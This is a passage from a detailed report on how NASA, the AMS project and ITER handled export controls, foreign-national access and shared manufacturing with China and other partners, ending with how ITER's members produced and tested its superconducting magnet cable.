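Bo Jiang, a Chinese citizen, worked at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia for a contractor, the National Institute of Aerospace. Wolf raised concerns about Jiang's access to NASA's technology. In March 2013 federal agents arrested Jiang at Dulles airport near Washington as he was leaving for China, and prosecutors accused him of giving false information to federal officials.

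Investigators examined nine computers and storage devices. According to a court statement quoted by his employer, NIA, none of the media he was trying to take to China contained classified information, export-controlled information or NASA proprietary data. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and they dropped the false-statement charge in a plea agreement. SpaceNews reported that the court found he had used a NASA laptop to download and watch copyrighted films and sexually explicit material. The court fined him $25 and ordered him to leave the country.

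Wolf was not satisfied. Jiang's former university was on the Entity List, and Jiang had been able to move around Langley without an escort. In the Washington Examiner's *Former NASA contractor agrees to deportation*, Wolf asked why anyone had given Jiang a NASA laptop and let him take it to China on an earlier trip. These were reasonable questions about access control, even though the search found no stolen technology. A technology control plan would normally have recorded Jiang's affiliations and set rules for the laptop before he started work.

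### The Kepler conference

At Wolf's urging, NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, stopped issuing new credentials to people from certain countries, including China, while the agency reviewed its background checks. That autumn astronomers were preparing the Second Kepler Science Conference, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, on results from a telescope that searched for planets around other stars. In late September 2013 the organisers learned that NASA had refused to register six Chinese colleagues. In a statement, they called the consequences of the law "deplorable".

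The refusal letters cited the Wolf Amendment, but NASA officials seem to have acted on the temporary restriction. Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013) describes this restriction as a policy covering citizens of eight countries. The restriction may no longer have been in force. Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reports that the people who turned the scientists away wrongly believed it was.

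Two prominent American planet hunters, Geoff Marcy of Berkeley and Debra Fischer of Yale, said they would boycott the meeting. Wolf then wrote to Bolden that his provision "primarily restricts bilateral, not multilateral, meetings". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* argued that Wolf was blaming NASA for a problem he had helped create.

Bolden's explanation partly supports that criticism. In *Email From NASA Administrator Bolden Regarding Chinese Attendance at NASA Meeting* (2013), sent to NASA staff and others, he wrote that mid-level managers at Ames had refused the applicants without consulting headquarters, after close scrutiny from Congress. The managers had good reason to be cautious, because admitting the wrong visitor could bring an inquiry. Turning away an astronomer usually carried little risk, but this time it caused an international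 row. Sheridan (2013) reported for the news agency AFP on 21 October that the six could register after all. NASA had corrected its guidance once a 16-day government shutdown ended.

### What the 2014 reviews found

Ames, like Langley, had problems. From 2009, federal investigators received complaints that foreign contractors at Ames had improper access to export-controlled information. Robinson (2014), speaking for NASA's inspector general, told Congress about a dispute at Ames over whether foreign nationals were working on ITAR technology. The dispute surfaced only when scientists wanted to publish a paper, many months after the work had begun. NASA had no efficient way to settle the question, and the dispute lasted for months.

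If ITAR covered the technology, the foreign staff should have had approval from the start. If it did not, the dispute delayed publication unnecessarily. Classifying the work before assigning staff to it would have prevented either problem.

In April 2014 GAO reported that weak export controls and lax procedures for foreign visitors at some NASA centres increased the risk of unauthorised access. NASA let each centre's director decide how much authority the export administrator had. Seven of the ten administrators were at least three management levels below their director, according to FreightWaves' *GAO cites weakness in NASA's export control policies*. An official in that position may find it hard to stop a project that senior managers want.

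The National Academy of Public Administration's *An Independent Review of Foreign National Access Management* (2014) examined how NASA centres admitted foreigners. NASA requested the review from the academy, which advises government on management, after Wolf's allegations about Langley and Ames. SpaceNews quotes the review's finding that there was "no systematic approach" across the agency, which left many centres with inadequate arrangements. The academy made 27 recommendations and advised NASA to run the system centrally. Congress later asked for a follow-up on each recommendation, which the academy delivered in 2016.

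GAO and the academy described a risk of unauthorised access, not proof that anyone had taken controlled technology. They recommended better access controls rather than the exclusion of any nationality. Their reviews help explain how one agency could let Jiang walk around Langley unescorted and then turn away six astronomers from a conference a few months later.

### Restrictions since 2025

On 5 September 2025 NASA went further than the Wolf Amendment required. It barred Chinese citizens with U.S. visas from its facilities, its supercomputers and video calls with NASA colleagues, according to *Trump admin escalates space race with China* (Freedman and Wattles, 2025). The restriction also applied to NASA-funded meetings, in person and online. Two people at the agency said it affected hundreds of researchers, while a NASA spokesperson put the number below 100.

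NASA's press secretary said the agency had acted to protect its work. When asked for the reasons, the press office sent a post by the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, about beating China to the Moon. It is not clear whether a particular incident led to the decision.

Export law would have let a Chinese climate scientist use published data on a NASA computer without a licence, but the new policy barred her from using the computer regardless of the data. The policy is easier to enforce than export law because a guard or network administrator only has to check a person's citizenship and visa. It also excludes many people whose work involves nothing sensitive.

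NASA then turned its attention to universities. The House Select Committee on China found that NASA had for years lacked a proper research security programme and had not systematically checked whether grantees complied. It also praised NASA for setting up a dedicated office and using software to look for problems. By June 2026 NASA had told some grantees that papers with Chinese co-authors might break the rules. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, adds that NASA warned some of these grantees of possible lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money paid on false statements.

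### Chinese hardware on the Space Station

AMS measures cosmic rays by bending their paths in a magnetic field. Samuel Ting, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the project, and the U.S. Department of Energy sponsors it. The project also includes institutes in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

Institutes in China built the permanent magnet at the centre of the detector. The magnet first flew on a space shuttle in 1998, in an early version of AMS. The team later planned to use a superconducting magnet on the station but returned to the Chinese one in 2010 because it could work for many years without liquid helium. The Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing worked with French and Italian groups on the calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles. Groups in Taiwan supplied electronics. The collaboration assembled the detector at CERN, and NASA's Johnson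 Space Center was responsible for safety and for fitting the detector to the shuttle and the station.

This division of work reduced how much American technology Chinese engineers needed to see. Sending a magnet from Beijing to Geneva is not an American export. The magnet's makers needed interface data and safety requirements, but not the design of the shuttle or the station.

It is less clear which licences the project used. GAO's 1999 list of NASA's individual Commerce licences for the station includes none for China, but it stops in May 1999, before most of the work on the final detector. The Department of Energy, universities and companies could also have obtained their own licences. AMS shows that Chinese institutes could supply major hardware for the station, but it provides little evidence of how American licensing officers handled them.

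The shuttle Endeavour carried AMS to the station in May 2011, a month after the first Wolf Amendment became law. The amendment's ban did not clearly apply to AMS, because the project was multilateral and its American sponsor was the Department of Energy, which it does not cover.

NASA relays the detector's data to the ground, and the collaboration runs AMS from a control room at CERN. Chinese members can work there or analyse the data at their home institutes, so they do not need to enter a NASA centre. The results are published, and export law does not restrict published physics. AMS papers usually have hundreds of authors from many countries, and the Select Committee excluded papers with very long author lists from its search for violations.

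### The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion argue that Chinese partners may steal American technology, or pass on what they learn legitimately to China's armed forces. There is some evidence for the first concern. A Chinese citizen named Huang worked as a contract scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from 1995 to 2001, and while there he founded a company intended for joint ventures with Chinese government and private bodies. According to the Justice Department, he pleaded guilty in a scheme to obtain American technology products by fraud, which is a different offence from taking NASA's data.

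A case at the University of Delaware is closer to what the Wolf Amendment was meant to prevent. In December 2024 the university settled civil allegations that it had failed to disclose a professor's Chinese government ties in connection with a NASA grant. The House Select Committee on China says that the professor, who had worked on satellite radar images, also led the science for a Chinese radar satellite, apparently around the same time as his U.S.-funded research. American money may have helped the Chinese project, but the committee's account does not prove that it did.

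The evidence of military ties is stronger. The committee searched ten years of publications for papers that acknowledged NASA funding and had authors only from the United States and China, and found hundreds that it considered possible violations. One NASA-supported paper, from 2025, had a co-author at Beihang University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001 for its work on rockets and drones. A 2020 paper on plasma physics had authors at NASA's Goddard centre and at Harbin Institute of Technology, another university with close ties to the Chinese military.

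Such papers show that American and Chinese researchers worked together, but not that anyone handed over controlled technology. The committee's concern is broader than export control. It argues that collaboration passes on methods and practical skill that readers cannot get from the finished paper. That is plausible, and export law does little to restrict such knowledge when it comes from fundamental research. The committee's figures do not measure how much of this knowledge reached a weapons programme, or how much American scientists learned in return.

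### The case against exclusion

Critics reply that exclusion deprives the United States of good science and has not held China back. In 2013 NASA almost lost six participants at a conference on distant planets, where the security risk was hard to see. In 2025 researchers lost computing time for climate studies, and NASA employees said that this was disrupting the agency's own work. Such cases are the clearest evidence of harm to American science, but projects that scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal are hard to count.

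The committee answers that multilateral work remains legal. AMS partly supports that argument, but it had a powerful sponsor outside NASA and was already built when the ban began. A small team with one Chinese partner would have to add a third partner, which it may not need, for its work to count as multilateral.

China's space station, Tiangong, is the usual evidence for the second point. China launched the first module in 2021 and finished assembling the basic station the following year, without access to the International Space Station. The Wolf Amendment cannot have caused the decision to build Tiangong, because the Chinese government had approved a crewed space programme with a station as its goal in 1992. Exclusion may still have strengthened the case for building it, and it left NASA with less direct contact with the station's engineers.

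## ITER: national export laws and a shared staff

Chinese institutes built the magnet for AMS, but China had no part in running the Space Station. China is a full member of ITER, as are Russia and the United States. All three sit on its governing Council, and their engineers work at the same site in southern France. The members left each government's export rules in force rather than writing a common law, and they set up committees to identify early where those rules might delay a delivery.

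### What Article 20 requires

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) entered into force in October 2007. Article 20 covers peaceful uses and non-proliferation. Under its fifth paragraph, the most important for exporters, a member does not have to hand over goods or know-how if its own export control or similar laws forbid it. If the US government refused a licence for a part that the United States owed to ITER, the country could withhold the part without breaking the agreement.

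The Space Station agreement has a similar escape clause, but it also lets a supplier attach a notice limiting the use of its data to the station. Article 20 of the ITER agreement has no such notices, but members may use what they receive or generate under the agreement only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone else for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose. A Chinese institute could therefore apply what it learned from ITER to a Chinese fusion reactor without breaching Article 20, although an annex on intellectual property sets further conditions. Members remain free to use technology they acquired or developed independently.

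Members must take "appropriate measures" to carry out Article 20 and must consult each other about any problems. If they still disagree, the agreement offers mediation, and arbitration only if the parties to the dispute accept it. Article 20 gives no member a right to inspect another's laboratories.

The agreement also has no specific rule for who makes a part when a government refuses to license it. The Council can reassign work between members, but only with the consent of the members concerned. A refusal late in construction could delay the whole machine, even if no member had breached the agreement.

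### Checking parts against the control lists

ITER's managers saw this risk early. Akko Maas, a senior officer at the organisation, spent months comparing the machine's parts with the members' control lists, which differ from country to country. He explained in the ITER Organization's *Anything to declare?* that ITER had to avoid the long delay that would follow if customs officers stopped a part on its way to the site.

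The Council had set up a Working Group on Export Control, Peaceful Uses and Non-Proliferation, chaired by Michael Roberts of the US Department of Energy. Its roughly twenty participants came from the members' governments, export control authorities and Domestic Agencies, the bodies through which members procure and deliver their shares of ITER. The group could not grant a licence or overrule a refusal. According to *Export Control* (Maas, 2013), its purpose was to help members understand each other's position, and it would not interfere with due process in any of them.

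The ITER Organization's *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo* (2010) reports that the organisation and the Domestic Agencies had each drafted lists of items that might need a licence, and that ITER was about to reconcile them. A common list lets planners see, for example, that a valve can leave one country freely but needs a licence to leave another, so they can apply in time. It cannot change any country's law. At the Tokyo meeting, the working group also discussed the test blanket modules, which will test ways of breeding fuel inside the reactor, and agreed to coordinate staff training.

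ITER may also develop technology that needs control. The Council must agree unanimously to propose such an item to the international bodies that draw up control lists, so any member can block a proposal. A government that wanted the item controlled can still put it on its own national list.

In 2013, Maas was ITER's contact person for export control, and France took part in the organisation's Export Control Management Board as the host state. France had an interest because anything ITER sent on to another country would leave from French territory. There appears to be no public account of the board's powers or decisions, or of what the Council's working group has done since 2013.

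### End-user certificates

An end-user certificate is a signed statement by the recipient of a controlled item about who will use it and for what. Suppose a Japanese company wants to supply ITER with a pump that is on Japan's control list. The company applies for an export licence from its government, which wants assurance that the pump will stay at ITER. ITER signs a certificate, the company adds it to the application, and the government decides whether to grant the licence. The certificate applies the general promise in Article 20 to one delivery and names a party that the licensing officer can hold responsible for keeping it.

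Maas reported in December 2013 that ITER had issued 20 of these certificates. ITER does not seem to have published a later count, but the number has probably grown, because the largest components reached the site later. Maas also reported that ITER had received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions. His slides do not explain this figure, but the context suggests that all of these documents were under export control. If so, ITER was handling far more controlled documents than controlled hardware.

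### The American route to a licence

The United States manages its share of ITER from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) was a notice to companies and universities working on the project. It made each of them responsible for its own compliance and strongly recommended that they contact the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before sending items or know-how to ITER or its partners.

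The Americans first had to settle whether Commerce or one of the nuclear agencies was in charge. The project office at Oak Ridge sent Commerce several classification requests, and as a result most of the project came under the EAR, with some exceptions. The Energy Department's rules, for example, cover supporting systems that could separate deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from ordinary hydrogen on a large scale, although they do not cover fusion reactors as such.

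One of these requests concerned the system that processes ITER's exhaust gas. ITER will burn deuterium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can increase the explosive power of nuclear weapons. Most of the fuel leaves the reactor unburnt, and the exhaust system recovers it and passes it on for separation. UT-Battelle, the company that runs Oak Ridge, submitted the request on 17 October 2007, a week before the ITER agreement entered into force.

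Commerce replied two days later. It classified the materials and equipment, and the technology for developing and using the system, as EAR99, a category for items not on the control list. In 2007 exporters could usually send EAR99 items to any ITER member, including China and Russia, without a licence. The ruling included a standard warning that an exporter would still need a licence if the recipient meant to use an item for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

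Even so, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which worked on the exhaust system's design, obtained a licence for this EAR99 technology in 2009. The reason may be that, according to the Oak Ridge notice, several ITER partners had "technical representatives" with ties to institutions of concern under part 744 of the EAR. Part 744 restricts exports to certain users and uses even when the item is not on the control list. The notice did not name the people or the institutions.

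### Published design and production know-how

Oak Ridge told suppliers that export controls did not cover design information already in the public domain, but could cover improvements to the design and the know-how needed to produce the parts. An engineer could therefore discuss a published drawing of an ITER component with a Chinese colleague without a licence, but might need one to explain how her company had solved a problem in manufacturing it.

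The distinction is easiest to see with a metal-hydride bed, which stores hydrogen isotopes by binding them in a metal. *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D* (Hollis and Maynard, 2015), a guide for researchers at Los Alamos, sets out the relevant entries on the Commerce list. Entry 1B231 covers storage systems of this kind for tritium plants, and entry 1E001 covers the technology for developing or producing them. These controls do not apply to a published paper about the bed.

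Hollis and Maynard described two ways to publish new research. The funding agency can record the work as fundamental research and approve the results for release, or ITER can clear them through its own export control review. They found that ITER's reviews had let researchers publish many projects without restriction. If neither route was available, the laboratory could share the results only with the recipients named in a licence.

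Los Alamos held three such licences:

| Licence | Classification | Technology | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| D408201 | EAR99 | Exhaust-processing system | February 2009 to February 2019 |
| D440757 | 1E201 | Method for analysing hazards in the tritium plant | January 2011 to January 2021 |
| D451817 | 1E001 | Fuel cycle | March 2011 to March 2021 |

Each licence covered the ITER Organization, all the member nations that had ratified the agreement, and their technical representatives. This was much simpler than a separate licence for each country or person. It also dealt with a gap in the EAR's rules for foreign employers. Those rules let regular employees of other nationalities see controlled technology after screening, but may not cover engineers who are still paid by an institute at home. Because the licences covered everybody, the laboratory had less need to separate its ITER colleagues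 by nationality. The lic
ence conditions are not public, and there seems to be no public record of whether Los Alamos renewed the licences.

Hollis and Maynard checked 19 entries on the Commerce list that might affect their laboratory's tritium research and concluded that only two did, 1E001 and 1E201. They set several others aside because the laboratory did not expect to ship equipment or tritium abroad. A company that delivered a storage bed or a powerful refrigeration unit to ITER would have to consider those entries again, so the list of two applies only to the laboratory's research and not to everything in ITER's tritium plant.

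Oak Ridge National Laboratory also shares information from the American part of the project with outsiders. Under its *Accessing ITER Information*, only US entities, including any company licensed to do business in the United States, may request this information. If it is under export control, a company officer must sign a transfer agreement. Oak Ridge passes requests for other members' information to the ITER Organization.

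### Recruits and secondees

According to the ITER Organization, ITER had 1,035 staff in 2021 and was recruiting from all its members. Under its *Staff Regulations* (2012), which it may have amended since, the organization advertises a post and the Domestic Agencies nominate candidates from among their own nationals. A selection board examines the candidates, and the Director-General appoints one. The Council can approve exceptions. The Director-General must also keep posts adequately balanced among the members in relation to their contributions.

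Each government therefore has a say in which of its citizens can apply. It may also ask to consult the Director-General before ITER renews the contract of someone from its country. Once appointed, however, staff must work only in ITER's interests and may not seek or accept instructions from any government. The ITER Agreement also forbids members from trying to influence staff.

This independence is harder for seconded staff to maintain. Like other staff, they promise to take no outside instructions, but they remain employees of a body that their Domestic Agency has chosen. ITER sends their appraisals to the agency, and their home organisation uses the appraisals to set their pay. Despite this promise, secondees who hope to return to a good job in Beijing or Oak Ridge have a reason to please people there.

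All staff must read ITER's security regulations when they start work and sign a declaration accepting disciplinary and financial responsibility for breaches. They need the Director-General's approval to make public statements about ITER's activities or give lectures directly connected with their work. These duties are the same for staff of every nationality.

ITER has less power over people it does not employ directly:

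| Group | Employer | What can follow a breach of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Directly employed staff | ITER | Written censure, loss of a pay step or award, demotion or dismissal |
| Seconded staff | A body chosen by the Domestic Agency | Measures set out in the secondment agreement |
| Project associates | Their home institute | Loss of access to the site, and any action by the institute |
| Contractors' workers | Their company | Loss of access to the site, and any action by the company |

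Staff immunity could also complicate criminal prosecutions. ITER staff have the legal immunity they need to do their jobs, and only a unanimous Council can waive it. If a court accepted that leaking controlled data was part of someone's official work, that person's own government might be able to block a prosecution by voting against a waiver.

### Who may open a document

*Internal Regulations* (Frentz, 2020) requires everyone who works at the site, both staff and contractors, to treat any information they obtain through their work there as confidential, keep their passwords to themselves and lock up documents that need special protection.

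ITER's document system gives each file a protection level and a list of groups that may read it. For example, ITER marked its *ITER Policy on Safety, Security, Quality and Environment Protection* (Perrier, 2025) "Non-Public - Unclassified" and opened it to groups such as its own staff, the Domestic Agencies, auditors and nuclear safety inspectors. Representatives of all seven Domestic Agencies, including the Russian one, reviewed it in July 2025. The groups reflect roles and employers, not citizenship. But a general safety policy contains little sensitive information, so it is weak evidence of how ITER treats controlled drawings.

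Contractors get narrower access. Under the *IO / In-Cash Contractor Documentation Exchange and Storage Working Instruction* (Parravicini and Pachueva, 2019), each contract had its own folder, with separate sections for incoming and outgoing documents. The contractor's people could see that folder, and ITER could admit anyone else the contract papers identified as involved in the work. Export-controlled documents had their own submission procedure.

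The rules on whether nationality affects access to controlled files are probably in ITER's Export Control Procedure, an internal document that does not appear to be public. There is therefore no public evidence of whether ITER closes some of these files to citizens of certain members, or whether it records who opens them. It is also unclear what happens when an American licence allows some colleagues to read a file but not others. ITER does not seem to have published a technology control plan that brings such rules together.

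### Visitors and site security

The ITER site is divided into areas that nobody may enter without authorisation. *ITER Site access Procedure* (Peaucelle and Rouxel, 2018) required a professional reason for every visit, except for special events such as open days, and limited each visit to the time strictly necessary. One person had to submit the request and another had to approve it, and neither could be the applicant. Badges had to be worn in plain view, and ITER's security division audited the system regularly.

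French authorities may carry out a background check on anyone who asks for access to the site. Depending on the result, ITER can refuse entry or attach conditions. One member's police and security services therefore do the vetting for a project of seven members. This arrangement follows from the ITER Agreement, which binds the organisation to French law on nuclear safety and protection from malicious acts.

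ITER's access procedure contains no rule against any nationality. Citizenship affects only which identity document applicants need. Europeans may show a national identity card, while others need a passport or a French residence permit. The French checks could still be stricter for applicants from some countries, but ITER's procedure does not include the criteria for those checks. In September 2025, by contrast, NASA barred Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings, whatever they worked on.

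Visitors must follow ITER's rules when taking photographs and need its approval to publish pictures of the work site. These measures protect against theft, sabotage and accidental disclosure, but do little to stop authorised engineers from remembering what they have read.

### Why rivals could share the work

ITER's subject matter made export control much easier than it would have been in most advanced engineering projects. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their research on magnetic fusion in 1958, and scientists have published on it ever since. The parties also had a complete engineering design before they signed the ITER Agreement. All the members therefore had access from the start to most of what an engineer needed to understand the machine.

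Few of the remaining items were militarily sensitive, and many of the sensitive ones involved tritium. China, Russia, India and France already had nuclear weapons, so American officials had less reason to fear that ITER would give these countries a new capability. The greater danger was that tritium technology might reach a weapons programme elsewhere, and Article 20 forbids members to pass it on for that purpose. In-kind contributions also reduced the know-how members had to share.

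In the Los Alamos licences, the American government approved exports of its tritium technology to every ITER member, although it could have tried to keep the technology from Chinese and Russian engineers inside the project. This made cooperation easier, but it also means the licences are not evidence that ITER could keep a secret from one of its own members. The Space Station partners faced a harder problem with the encryption of commands, which they solved by letting Russia use a separate system.

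It is difficult to judge how well ITER's controls have worked. There seems to be no public report of a member diverting ITER technology to weapons, but no one has published an audit comparable to GAO's review of NASA's exports for the Space Station. Every two years the Council appoints an independent assessor with full access to ITER's records, but the assessor's task is to judge how efficiently managers run the organisation. Maas set out to prevent export licensing from delaying deliveries, but ITER has not published how many it delayed.

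## ITER's superconducting cable: one specification, several makers

Six of ITER's seven members made the same superconducting cable for the reactor's main magnets, using wire that eight companies produced by two processes. Each maker had to prove that its cable worked but, as with other in-kind contributions, could keep most of the manufacturing details secret.

### Procurement arrangements

The ITER Organization gets most of the machine from its members' Domestic Agencies rather than buying it directly. In a procurement arrangement with the Organization, an agency promises to deliver a part that meets ITER's requirements. The agency then invites tenders under its own country's rules and signs a contract with a manufacturer. Devred, Backbier and colleagues report in *Challenges and Status of ITER Conductor Production* that about 90 percent of the agreed construction value was to arrive as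 parts and the rest in cash. Europe took on five elevenths of the total and each of the other six members one eleventh.

The manufacturer's contract is with the agency, so ITER receives only the documents that the arrangement requires. The ITER Organization's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012) covers American instruments that measure the plasma, and its main text is just 13 pages long. Its management rules are in the organization's *Annex A to Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012), which refers to general ITER rules on exchanging and storing documents and on contractors' deviations from the requirements.

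How much a member keeps to itself depends largely on the type of specification. Slides from the ITER Organization (2011) list three types. Under a functional specification, ITER states what the part must do and the member designs it. Under a detailed-design specification, ITER supplies the concept and the member works out the details. Under a build-to-print specification, ITER supplies the detailed design, and the member prepares only the workshop drawings and makes the part.

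A functional specification protects both the design and the manufacturing know-how, while build-to-print protects only the know-how. That know-how can still be very valuable. For example, a drawing gives the diameter of a wire but not the method for making 10 kilometres of it without a break.

ITER used both approaches in its superconducting cable. *ITER Conductors from Design, through Specification, Qualification, Production and Test* (Bruzzone, 2015) explains that ITER issued a functional specification for the wire and a blueprint for twisting the wires into a cable and enclosing it in steel. Bruzzone worked at the Swiss institute that tested the cable.

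### Credit for finished parts

Each member earns credit for the parts it supplies, measured in the ITER Unit of Account, a currency that exists only inside the project. According to the ITER Organization, the members created it because wages, material costs and exchange rates would change during construction and differ between countries. When the signed arrangements totaled about 2.011 million units, the ITER Organization valued them at roughly €3.13 billion, or about €1,560 per unit.

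A member earns the same credit for a part whatever its agency spends. If a part is valued at 10,000 units, or about €15.6 million, the member earns 10,000 units whether it makes the part for €12 million or €25 million. ITER therefore does not need to inspect a manufacturer's accounts to value its work, which helps companies keep their costs and methods private. The ITER Organization adjusts the values each year for agreed changes to the arrangements.

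Members also pay in cash, and the split between cash and in-kind contributions varies from year to year. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind for 2024.

### What members must license to each other

Article 10 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* commits the members to the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate for ITER. ITER must publish its scientific results or make them widely available, after allowing time for patent applications. An annex sets out who owns each kind of knowledge and who else may use it.

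The annex separates background property from generated property. Background property is what a company or institute developed before the agreement took effect in October 2007, or later but outside the agreement's scope. Generated property comes from work done under the agreement.

| Knowledge | Owner | Use in publicly funded fusion research | Use in commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member or its contractor | The member or contractor | Free licence for ITER and every other member | Licence for other members, on terms at least as good as any outside customer gets |
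| Generated by ITER staff, including secondees | ITER | Free licence for every member | Licence for members on the same principle |
| Background property in a part, other than trade secrets | Its existing owner | Free licence for ITER and every other member, if ITER needs the property to build, run or repair the machine | Best efforts to supply the part on reasonable terms or license the property |
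| Background trade secrets in a part | Their existing owner | ITER may use them for its own machine if it needs them; for other members, best efforts to sell either a licence or the finished item | Best efforts to supply the part on reasonable terms or license the secret |

The choice in the last row matters most to a company with a valuable process. Suppose a Japanese wire maker has used a secret cleaning bath since 2001, and a Chinese institute wants the same wire for a publicly funded reactor. The company can satisfy the annex by offering to sell the institute the wire, without revealing the bath.

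ITER has a stronger claim. If it needs the secret to repair the machine, the Japanese agency must make sure that ITER gets a free licence. The company can mark the information as confidential and hand it over under a confidentiality arrangement. ITER must pay compensation if it misuses the secret.

The company has less protection if it invents a better bath while working on its ITER contract. That bath is generated property, and the annex makes no exception for generated trade secrets. The other members are entitled to a free licence for public fusion research, and a member that owns such property must give them details of it. Companies therefore have a reason to show that a technique predates ITER or came from other work. They may also have less reason to write things down, because the annex covers only documented know-how, which excludes an experienced technician's feel for a drawing machine.

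Under Article 20, national export law takes priority over all of this. Otherwise, the licences remain in force after a member withdraws, as do that member's obligations to the others. Members must keep records of the licences they grant and let each other see them, but there seems to be no public record of how often anyone has requested a licence.

### Six members and eight wire makers

The cable in ITER's toroidal field coils, the 18 magnets that surround the plasma and hold it in place, carries 68,000 amperes. Copper would overheat at that current, so the makers used niobium-tin, a compound that conducts electricity without resistance when it is cold enough, even in a strong magnetic field.

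Niobium-tin is too brittle to draw into wire or wind into a coil, so the wire makers drew strands 0.82 millimetres thick with the niobium and tin in separate parts. Cable makers twisted 900 of these strands together with 522 copper ones, and other companies pulled the cable through a steel jacket up to 760 metres long. The coil makers, in Europe and Japan, wound the cable into shape and then baked it at around 650°C, which turned the niobium and tin into the superconducting compound.

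In the bronze process, the tin starts out in the bronze that surrounds the niobium filaments. The bronze hardens as it is drawn, so the maker has to soften it repeatedly with heat. In the internal-tin process, the tin sits in separate cores inside the copper, and the wire can be drawn without softening. Internal-tin wire usually carries more current, while bronze wire is more consistent and often loses less energy when the magnetic field changes.

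| Member | Share of the cable | Wire, in tonnes | Wire makers | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25% | 125 | Hitachi Cable, Jastec | Bronze |
| Europe | 20.2% | 100 | Bruker, Oxford Superconducting Technology | Bronze and internal tin |
| South Korea | 20.2% | 100 | Kiswire Advanced Technology | Internal tin |
| Russia | 19.3% | 97 | Chepetsky Mechanical Plant | Bronze |
| United States | 8% | 40 | Luvata, Oxford Superconducting Technology | Internal tin |
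| China | 7.5% | 38 | Western Superconducting Technology | Internal tin |

The shares come from the ITER Organization's *The end of a nine-year journey* (2017), which puts the total at 88 kilometres of cable with a market value of about €350 million. India made none of the cable. The tonnages are estimates, calculated by applying the shares to the roughly 500 tonnes of wire that the companies produced. The American estimate agrees with the 40 tons reported in US ITER's *Toroidal Field Coil Conductor* (2026).

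Members also bought from each other. *F4E and US ITER share Nb3Sn strand supplier* (Devred, 2011) describes how Oxford Superconducting Technology, an American company, supplied both the American and the European agencies. South Korea paid Europe's contractor to put its cable into jackets. An Italian factory made the last length from American cable and from steel tubes that the American agency had bought in Japan.

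### What the specification left open

ITER's wire specification fixed the diameter to within five thousandths of a millimetre. It also set limits on properties such as copper content, energy losses and the current the wire could carry. Every wire had to carry at least 190 amperes at a field of 12 tesla and 4.2 kelvin. Vostner, Jewell and Pong (2017), in *Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production*, found that the bronze wires carried 190 to 255 amperes and the internal-tin wires 240 to 315. ITER raised the limit on energy losses for some companies that asked.

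The companies could choose how to arrange the filaments inside the wire, and no two chose the same arrangement. The ITER Organization's *Team work celebrated at last Conductor Meeting* quotes Arnaud Devred, who led ITER's work on superconductors, calling the result the "TF strand zoo".

A company cannot hide this arrangement from its customers, because anyone can cut a wire and look at the end under a microscope. Vostner and colleagues published cross-sections of all eight wires. The coil makers also had to know how long to bake each wire and at what temperature, which is part of the recipe. A company could more easily keep the earlier steps secret, including how it assembled the metal billet, how fast it drew the wire and what it did when the wire broke.

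Even small changes to those steps could matter. At one bronze-wire company, which Vostner and colleagues call Supplier C, wire suddenly began breaking much more often although the process had not changed. Investigators mainly blamed a new layout of the factory floor. Even a full set of Supplier C's drawings would not have shown a competitor how to avoid this.

### The same test for every maker

A wire that passes its tests alone can still fail inside a cable. When current flows, the magnetic field pushes the strands sideways, and the brittle filaments inside them may bend and crack. Every maker's cable therefore had to pass a test at SULTAN in Villigen, Switzerland, the only facility that could test full-size cable of this kind.

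A SULTAN sample is two pieces of cable, each 3.6 metres long. The operators cool it, apply the magnetic field and send 68,000 amperes through it. They then raise the temperature until a tiny voltage shows that the cable is beginning to lose its superconductivity. This temperature, called the current-sharing temperature, had to be above 5.8 kelvin after 1,000 cycles of loading.

Each agency had to pass this test with a trial cable before it placed its production contract. SULTAN later tested samples from about a quarter of the production lengths. Preparing and testing one sample took about three months, so ITER could not test every length and relied on measurements of the wire to catch changes between samples.

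The results were comparable because everyone measured in the same way. ITER paid for improvements in how technicians prepared the samples, and all six agencies agreed to the final procedure. Before testing wire, laboratories had to measure reference wires correctly. The agencies' own laboratories then repeated the companies' measurements, at first on every batch and later on about a quarter of them. One company's figures for energy losses were always too low. CERN, ITER's reference laboratory for wire, confirmed the higher figures from the repeat measurements, and investigators concluded that the company was damaging its samples while preparing them.

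Companies entered their results in a common database that hid each company's data from the others. By late 2013 it had about 150 users, and ITER had used it to clear about 6,900 control points, the stages at which a company needed approval to continue. Vostner and colleagues reported each company's performance, including how well it controlled its process, under a letter from A to H instead of its name.

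One early Japanese sample failed at SULTAN, and others gave erratic results, probably because technicians had cut them from near the front end of the cable. A cable rotates as a machine pulls it into its jacket, in some cases more than 100 times, and this loosens the twist near that end. Later samples, cut elsewhere, passed. Engineers could identify the likely cause by measuring the cable, without asking how the companies drew their wire.

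Letting each company choose its own process caused trouble for other companies. The specification required a thin chromium coating on the wire. Seven companies used the usual form of chromium plating, and the eighth used a less toxic one, which passed every test on the wire. When a cable maker began twisting that wire, the coating peeled off in chips about a millimetre long. Engineers had to adjust the cabling equipment until the coating stayed on.

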